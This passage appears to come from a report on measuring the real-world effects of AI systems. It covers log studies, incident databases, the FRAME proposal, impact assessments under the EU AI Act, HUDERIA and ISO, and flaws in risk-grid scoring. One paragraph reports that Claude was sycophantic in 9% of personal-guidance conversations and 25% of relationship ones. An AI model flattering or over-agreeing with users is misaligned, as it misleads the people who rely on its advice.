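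The share could even rise without any change in the number of worrying conversations. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 20 are worrying and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, users will rate only 600 conversations, and the worrying share will rise from 2% to 3.3%.

Another difficulty is that users choose how they use a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared voice and text in a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations. Most of the emotional cues studied, such as signs of loneliness or affectionate language, appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations. But in the accompanying randomised trial, by Fang and colleagues, people assigned to voice were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to text, after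 adjustment for time spent. People who want company may prefer to talk, which could explain the difference in the logs. The logs alone would have been a poor guide to the effect of voice, though the findings don't strictly conflict, because the logs measured what people said and the trial measured how they felt.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or who the user would have asked instead. If the alternative was a loyal friend, that friend might have been just as quick to blame the other partner. Anthropic proposes interviewing users afterwards. Interviews would show what users did, but users may not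 know what they would have done without the advice.

### Consent and outside access

Participants in a trial agree to a particular study, whereas Claude's users accept a privacy policy that allows Anthropic to analyse aggregated, anonymised data, and many have probably never read it. The partners and colleagues they write about haven't agreed to any use of their information. Asking each user for permission would be more respectful, but it could bias the results, because people who are embarrassed about depending on a chatbot may well refuse. A company could instead tell users plainly about the research, let them opt out, and publish the share who opt out.

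Outside researchers usually have to choose between a company's own analyses and public collections of conversations that may not be typical. Anthropic (2026) piloted an alternative with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each group used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study its own questions in roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

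The groups saw only categories and percentages. They tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when used on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information, and material that might help people misuse Claude. It had no other say over the findings, and the groups could publish results it disliked.

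METR is using this access to estimate how much time coding agents save. Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares that estimate with the time the task actually took. In an earlier study, Claude's estimates correlated with developers' actual times, but they could still be consistently too high. If Claude estimates two hours for every task that takes one hour without AI, a developer who saves no time by using AI will appear to have finished in half the time.

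The pilot improves on company-only research, but Anthropic still chose the participants, and the researchers could not check Claude's classifications against the conversations. An independent auditor, bound by confidentiality, could do so by reading a small random sample of conversations from users who had given permission.

### Incident reports and the missing denominator

Incident databases depend on people noticing that something has gone wrong. The public AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. A useful report gives the system's version, what the system did, what the user did next and who was hurt.

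Editors then classify the incident by the type of system, the type of harm and how far the AI contributed. Two editors might reasonably disagree about the AI's contribution if, for example, a customer misread a label and also got bad advice from the pharmacy's chatbot. Severity needs its own scale, which might run from a harmless error through temporary injury to death. The pharmacy should record actual and potential severity separately, because a deadly recommendation that a pharmacist catches in time injures nobody but still needs urgent attention.

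Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare incident reports to medical case reports. One well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible and alert evaluators to a problem they had never considered. But even a long list of cases doesn't show how common the harm is. Suppose two chatbots have each prompted 20 reports of serious injury:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
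| Reports | 20 | 20 |
| Uses | 1 million | 100 million |
| Reports per million uses | 20 | 0.2 |

Two chatbots can have the same number of reports even when their rates of reports per use differ a hundredfold. Without the number of uses, a reader can't tell whether a chatbot with many reports is dangerous or just popular. The number of reports can also double while the rate falls, if use triples over the same period.

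Even the number of uses isn't enough to compare the harm, because many people never report it:

reports ÷ uses = injuries per use × share of injuries reported

Suppose a database holds 20 injury reports for each of two chatbots. Hospitals use chatbot A and must report injuries, so half of them reach the database. The public uses chatbot B at home, and only one injury in 200 is reported. Chatbot A has then caused 40 injuries and B has caused 4,000. If people used A 1 million times and B 100 million times, both caused 40 injuries per million uses. To compare chatbots this way, developers would have to publish how much people use their systems, and researchers would have to estimate how many injuries go unreported, perhaps by following up a random sample of users. Everyone would also have to agree whether a "use" means a message, a conversation or a day.

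Schwartz and Waters warn that incident logs lag behind events and are prone to survivorship bias. For example, people who abandon a chatbot after a bad experience may leave no report, so its remaining users seem more satisfied. Publicity can also increase reporting. If a newspaper covers one poisoning, people may report older cases, raising the monthly count even if the chatbot has become safer.

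### A field study of AI at work

Small changes in how people work, such as answering a few messages over lunch, can transform a job, but nobody files incident reports about them. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, studied such changes with Aruna Ranganathan at a US technology company with 200 employees. Ye described the research to Counts, of the university's business school. Over eight months, Ye regularly watched people work, attended their meetings and held more than 40 interviews about how their days had changed since they began using generative AI.

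Ye and Ranganathan found that AI intensified work instead of freeing up time. Employees took on other people's tasks or ones they wouldn't have attempted before. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI processes running while they did something else. They often did this without being asked. In the moment they described momentum and new abilities, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off.

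A trial that times individual tasks could miss this effect. Suppose AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 45, and a worker responds by doing 12 a day instead of 8. The working day grows from eight hours to nine, even though each task takes less time. The employer may see a productivity gain, at least until tired staff start making mistakes.

The study was still in progress when Ye and Ranganathan described it in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. It covers one company and has no comparison group without AI. A new product or more demanding managers could also have lengthened the working day. The observations are good evidence of how AI can intensify work, but they don't show how often it does so elsewhere.

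Studies at many sites can help to separate the effect of AI from other changes. Suppose the pharmacy chain introduces its chatbot at ten branches. Over the next year, medication errors there rise from 10 to 14 per 10,000 prescriptions, while at ten branches without it they rise from 10 to 13. The estimated effect of the chatbot is

(14 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 1 extra error per 10,000 prescriptions

A manager who looked only at the first ten branches would have blamed the chatbot for four. The estimate assumes that errors would otherwise have risen equally in both groups, which is more plausible if the chain chooses at random which branches get the chatbot first. The prescription records include every customer, so they can also show harm to people who never used the chatbot, such as those who got rushed advice after a branch cut its staff.

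### What FRAME proposes

Few organisations could run a study like this themselves. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, aims to run large trials for many organisations. Its director, Schwartz, founded NIST's ARIA programme, according to the interview *Beyond the Benchmark*.

Schwartz and Waters set out the plan in March 2026. They use "user entropy", a term Waters coined, for the variation in how people phrase requests, interpret replies and fit AI into their work. One pharmacy customer might list every medicine they take and double-check the answer, while another might type four words and do as the chatbot says. Benchmarks usually exclude this variation, and FRAME is intended to measure it. The paper gives no formula for user entropy, so no one can calculate it yet.

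The paper also distinguishes three layers of evidence. Abstract knowledge, from benchmarks and similar tests, covers what a model can do in principle. Contextual knowledge covers what happened in a particular setting, and comes from sources such as incident reports, pilots and Ye's field study. Systematic knowledge covers patterns across many organisations over time. Schwartz and Waters most want to add this last layer, which they compare to epidemiological surveillance.

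FRAME's testing sandbox is meant to have thousands of remote participants carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Participants would report what they did, including when they worked around the AI or gave up on it, while software logged their steps. A scripted program would run the same scenarios without human participants. People and an AI judge would classify both sets of results, which would show where the scripted runs differed from human use.

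The metrics hub would turn the results into indicators for managers and policymakers. Schwartz and Waters sketch six families of indicators, covering usage, working patterns, differences between groups, warning signs of harm, value to organisations and long-term social effects. A hospital might learn how many nurses in the trial stopped using a note-taking tool, and how much time the others spent correcting its notes.

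Most of this work is still a proposal. The paper describes the infrastructure as under development and leaves the exact formulas and data formats for later. The project's web page, Virginia State University's *FRAME*, names the project's leaders and invites people to join but reports no trials. As of early December 2026, FRAME appears to have published no results.

The sandbox would also differ somewhat from actual use. To protect confidential data, FRAME plans to recreate workplaces with substitute tasks rather than use organisations' own records. A nurse on the panel would have no real patient waiting and no manager to please, so the trials would resemble larger, repeated versions of ARIA's field tests. They would also reveal little about people who never use AI. FRAME could check how much the artificial setting matters by running the same study in the sandbox and at several real hospitals,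 then comparing how often nurses overrode the tool.

Organisations that sponsor a trial can choose its questions, but FRAME's rules bar them from choosing its methods or deciding what it publishes. This protects individual results, though a sponsor can still avoid asking whether its product harms anyone.

### Finding harm after it has happened

Monitoring can detect an injury only after it has happened. Suppose 1% of injured customers report their injuries, and the pharmacy investigates after three reports. By then, the chatbot will have injured about 300 people. If 20% reported, it would have injured about 15. Easier reporting would therefore prevent many injuries, but 15 injuries would still be a lot of harm from a flaw that a test could have found.

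The pharmacy can reduce injuries by checking a sample of the chatbot's conversations for dangerous replies. If one dangerous reply in 50 injures someone, there will be about 50 dangerous replies for every injury, so pharmacists may spot the problem before anyone is hurt. Releasing the chatbot to 1% of customers first would also limit the harm, although a rare failure would then take about a hundred times as long to appear. OpenAI uses difficult test conversations alongside its monitoring, partly because real cases are so rare.

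Slow harms have to be measured starting before release. A school that wants to know whether its chatbot weakens teachers' ability to write quizzes should have them write one before they get access, and another without the chatbot each year after that. If the school waits until the quizzes are noticeably worse, it will have no record of how good they used to be, and some teachers may never have written one on their own.

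## Turning evidence into a risk rating and a decision

A manager who has test results, survey answers and incident reports still has to decide whether to use the system. Many organisations use an impact assessment to do this. The final draft of guidance from ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines an impact assessment as a formal, documented process for considering how an AI system affects individuals, groups and societies.

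### The steps of an impact assessment

The pharmacy would start by describing how its chatbot is used. The chatbot answers questions about medicines on the website, in about 100,000 conversations a year, and customers with urgent symptoms are supposed to phone instead. The description should also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a parent asking for a baby's dose.

At this stage the pharmacy can still drop the chatbot. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide to assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, includes "zero questions" for deciding whether to go ahead, such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether the organisation has the staff and money to manage the risks. In the pharmacy's case, a printed leaflet might do most of what the chatbot does.

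The pharmacy then lists the people affected, starting with customers. Some customers buy medicines for children or elderly relatives, who are affected even though they never see the chatbot. Pharmacists are affected too, because they have to deal with its mistakes. The assessors rate the likelihood and severity of each possible harm.

Next, the assessors choose measures to address the risk. HUDERIA ranks these in order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the people harmed to their earlier situation, and compensate them. The pharmacy could avoid most dangerous advice by having the chatbot pass every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. It should test this measure before rating the risk again with the measure in place, because a filter that catches 95% of scripted questions may catch far fewer of the ones customers write.

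A named person then decides whether to release the chatbot, release it with limits or reject it. Before testing, the pharmacy should write down which results would lead it to reject the chatbot, because a manager who has already paid for one may find reasons to accept almost any result.

The last step is review. ISO recommends considering a new assessment when the users, data, system performance or law changes, and carrying it out before making the change that prompted it. If the pharmacy wants to offer the chatbot to hospital patients, it should reassess the risks before any of them use it.

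### Two harms with the same score

Assessors often record likelihood and severity ratings on a five-by-five grid and multiply them. Suppose the pharmacy rates likelihood as 1 if a harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations and 5 if it occurs in more than one in 100. For severity, 1 is an inconvenience and 5 is serious injury or death.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
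|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 5** | **5** | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| **Likelihood 4** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| **Likelihood 3** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| **Likelihood 2** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **Likelihood 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5** |

The pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours in one conversation in 50, which scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, so its risk score is 5 × 1 = 5. It also approves a dangerous combination of drugs that puts a customer in hospital in one conversation in 50,000, which scores 1 × 5 = 5. Over a year, the first fault causes 2,000 wasted journeys and the second causes two hospital stays. If the pharmacy acts only on scores of 10 or more, it will do nothing about either fault, and it would never act on a harm with a likelihood of 1, even a fatal one.

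Multiplying the ratings treats them as quantities, but they are only ranks. A severity of 5 means "worse than 4", and nobody has shown that it is five times as bad as 1. On some grids, each level stands for roughly ten times the level below. Expected harm is then proportional to

10^(likelihood rating + severity rating)

so the sum of the ratings gives the right order and the product may not. A harm rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity has a product of 5, while one rated 2 and 3 has a product of 6. The sums are 6 and 5, so the harm with the lower product is actually ten times as large.

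The levels are also so wide that a thousandfold drop in dangerous answers can leave the score unchanged. One dangerous answer in 50,000 conversations and one in 50 million both get a likelihood of 1, although the first means two injured customers a year and the second means one every 500 years.

A rating can also look far more certain than it is. If the pharmacy finds no dangerous answers in 300 test conversations, an assessor may well enter a 1. But at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 1%, a hundred times the limit for that rating. Justifying the 1 from testing alone would take about 30,000 conversations with no dangerous answers. The pharmacy should therefore record the evidence next to each rating, along with the range of likelihoods consistent with it.

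A grid is still useful for a first sorting. It takes an afternoon and requires a team to consider severity as well as frequency, which a simple error rate does not. Problems arise when the team keeps only the product of the two ratings.

### Scale, scope, reversibility and probability

Human-rights methods divide severity into parts. HUDERIA uses three, following the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights. Scale is how serious the harm is, scope is how many people it affects and for how long, and reversibility is how far those people can return to their earlier situation. HUDERIA treats probability as a separate, fourth variable.

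| | Wrong opening hours | Approval of a dangerous drug combination |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A wasted journey | A hospital stay, possibly death |
| Scope | About 2,000 customers a year | About two customers a year |
| Reversibility | The customer comes back the next day | The damage may be permanent |
| Probability | 1 in 50 conversations | 1 in 50,000 conversations |

HUDERIA also asks assessors to consider exposure, meaning the proportion of a group that is harmed. If the pharmacy has 40,000 customers, two injuries a year harm one customer in 20,000. But if both injuries occur among the 400 customers who take nine or more medicines, one in 200 of that group is hurt each year.

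Counting the people affected can also understate a risk. The Council of Europe's example of a system that affects few people is a chatbot that a local charity uses to tell survivors of domestic violence about their legal rights and available shelters. The chatbot would get a low rating for scope, but a wrong answer could send someone back to a violent partner.

HUDERIA suggests that any method of combining the variables take account of both grave harms to a few people and minor harms to many. It lets users choose a formula, a grid or a set of rules, so a user could multiply all four ratings and end up with the same problem. A simple rule that sends any grave and irreversible harm to the chief pharmacist for a decision, whatever its probability, would work better for the pharmacy.

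### What the main instruments ask for

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment, so the publicly owned rail operator would probably have to assess its hiring tool if it were in the EU. The pharmacy probably wouldn't, because Annex III does not list advice on medicines.

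The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also clarifies a grace period under which types of system already on the market have no additional obligations as long as their design stays the same. An organisation that uses an older product may therefore have longer.

The assessment has six parts:

- how the organisation will use the system
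- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation must send the results to a market surveillance authority and keep them up to date. Article 27 doesn't require the organisation to wait for the authority's approval, test the system with users or consult anyone affected. The Act's preamble only suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

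The rail operator could therefore write that "staff will review every ranking" without checking whether staff who have two minutes per application actually do. Other articles require the developer to test a high-risk system, and the operator must consider the information the developer provides. But the developer may never have tested the tool with recruiters as rushed as the operator's.

The 2026 regulation also lets organisations refer to a data protection assessment where it already meets one of these obligations. This saves repetition, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that it could narrow the fundamental rights assessment to data protection. The rail operator's tool could handle personal data lawfully and still reject good applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from others. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire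 for fundamental rights assessments, and its questions will influence how much organisations investigate. Mantelero (2024) had already proposed the main elements of a template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*.

HUDERIA is non-binding guidance from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It covers consultation in much more detail than Article 27. Assessors identify the people most at risk and those with least influence over the system, then choose a way to involve them that suits their needs. But consultation is optional, and an organisation can choose which parts of HUDERIA to use. Assessors may base probability estimates on data, judgement or both.

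The standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is also guidance, intended for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The final draft recommends a consistent, documented process and suggests making someone responsible for contact with people who can contribute, such as engineers, lawyers and labour representatives. An organisation may assess only its high-risk systems if it writes down what counts as high-risk.

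NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary but goes further on testing. It recommends measuring a system's performance under conditions similar to those in which people will use it. Any human participants should be representative of the relevant population. The framework also recommends consulting users and affected communities, but only as far as the organisation's risk tolerance requires, and NIST doesn't set that tolerance. NIST's newer TEVV-Athlon draft can help an organisation plan the tests, and a CoRIx tree could summarise some of the results.

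| Instrument | Tests with users | Consultation of affected people | Documented judgement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Not required | Not required | Required | Yes, for the organisations it covers, from 2 December 2027 |
| HUDERIA | Not required | Optional, with detailed guidance | Recommended | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Not required | Suggested | Recommended | No |
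| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Recommended where relevant | Recommended as needed | Recommended | No |

The only binding instrument of the four thus requires a document but no new evidence from users. A careless organisation can complete all six parts of an Article 27 assessment without the trial results and interviews that a conscientious one could include. Lack of skill may also be a problem. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reports in a press release, FRA (2025), that many people who work with high-risk AI don't know how to assess these risks systematically. The agency interviewed only 38 people, in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, so its finding doesn't show how common the problem is.

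### Can a risk score be objective?

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that company risk scores rest heavily on subjective judgement. A team typically discusses a system, then scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The first number anyone mentions tends to anchor the rest, and a recent scandal can make one kind of failure seem more likely than it is. The team also has a motive to rate the risk low, because a high rating may delay the launch.

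Murphy and Matthews cite expensive failures, such as the $304 million that the property company Zillow lost when its pricing system overvalued houses. These cases show that companies can badly misjudge a system, but not that subjective scoring was the cause. The argument about bias and incentives is strong enough without the US executive order they also cite, which calls for AI free from "ideological bias". The order concerns what AI systems produce, so it doesn't follow that a company's risk scores have to meet the same standard.

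Their remedy is a list of 64 observable factors in seven categories. Instead of guessing how likely a biased decision is, the team checks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is and how many incidents there have been. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each relevant factor. For the exposure of sensitive data, a system with many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data would get an impact rating of at least 4. The team can then calculate

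risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

with all three ratings from 1 to 5.

With the checklist, a team that has never tested for bias has to admit it in writing, and after an incident an auditor can check whether the answers were true. An executive also learns more from "no bias testing, 50,000 applicants a year" than from "medium risk".

The arithmetic is less convincing. A control rating of 5 reduces every score to zero, however bad the harm, and even the worst rating reduces the score by a fifth. With likelihood and impact both at 5, raising the control rating from 4 to 5 lowers the score from 5 to 0, so the result can depend heavily on one judgement about how well the safeguards work.

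Counting factors can also underrate a grave harm. A chatbot for a few hundred seriously ill patients may have only one or two of the impact factors in a category, and so get a 2 or 3, even though a mistake could kill someone. Murphy and Matthews let assessors adjust the count, but an assessor who raises the 2 to a 5 is using judgement again.

Critics of objective scores can go further and argue that severity always involves values. No measurement can establish whether 2,000 wasted journeys are worse than one hospital stay, or whether losing a job opportunity to a biased ranking is worse than losing money. A list of factors still depends on value judgments, because somebody chose the factors and gave them equal weight. If these judgments are inevitable, it is better to make them openly so that the people affected can object.

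HUDERIA reflects some of this thinking. It asks assessors to consider how their own background, training and employer affect which harms they notice, and to look for missing viewpoints. A team of healthy pharmacists might realise that none of them has ever had to manage nine medicines at once. The pharmacy could also use a survey of how customers perceive the risks.

But openness doesn't guarantee a fair decision. The most senior person may still get their way, and a company can openly explain why it values speed over safety. An open process also doesn't correct optimism about facts, which is the problem Murphy and Matthews want to solve.

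The two positions are closer than they appear. Murphy and Matthews say that eliminating subjective judgement is "neither possible nor desirable", and aim to remove only the unnecessary part. A checklist is most useful for facts, such as how many people use a system and whether anyone has tested it. A named person should decide how much weight to give a death, a lost job or a wasted journey, and give reasons that others can read. The pharmacy could record the facts and the weights separately, so that a customer who disputes a rating can see which to challenge.

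### Whether two assessors would agree

Small disagreements about ratings can change the score a lot. If one assessor rates a harm 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, and another rates it 4 for both, the products are 9 and 16. With a threshold of 10, only the second assessor would require the company to act. People often disagree about whether a single chatbot reply is safe, so they could easily differ by a level when they rate a whole system.

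Murphy and Matthews expect their factors to make ratings more consistent, but they report no test of this and say the framework still needs testing. Two assessors might well disagree about whether 10,000 users is a "high number" or whether a postcode is sensitive data.

Researchers could give 40 assessors the same files on ten AI systems, with half the assessors using an ordinary grid and half using the 64 factors. If ratings of the same system varied less in the second group, the factors would have improved consistency. To check whether the ratings were also more accurate, the researchers would need to choose systems whose later record of incidents they know but the assessors don't. Consistent ratings could still be inaccurate, since a checklist that leaves out a harm could lead everyone to the same wrong score.

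They could then give all the assessors the measured failure rates and ask them to rate again. As with surveys of the public, this would help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values.

The pharmacy can do a small version of this itself. Two people rate each harm separately before they discuss it, and they record both ratings in the file. If the ratings differ by more than one level, the chief pharmacist reads both raters' reasons before deciding whether to release the chatbot.
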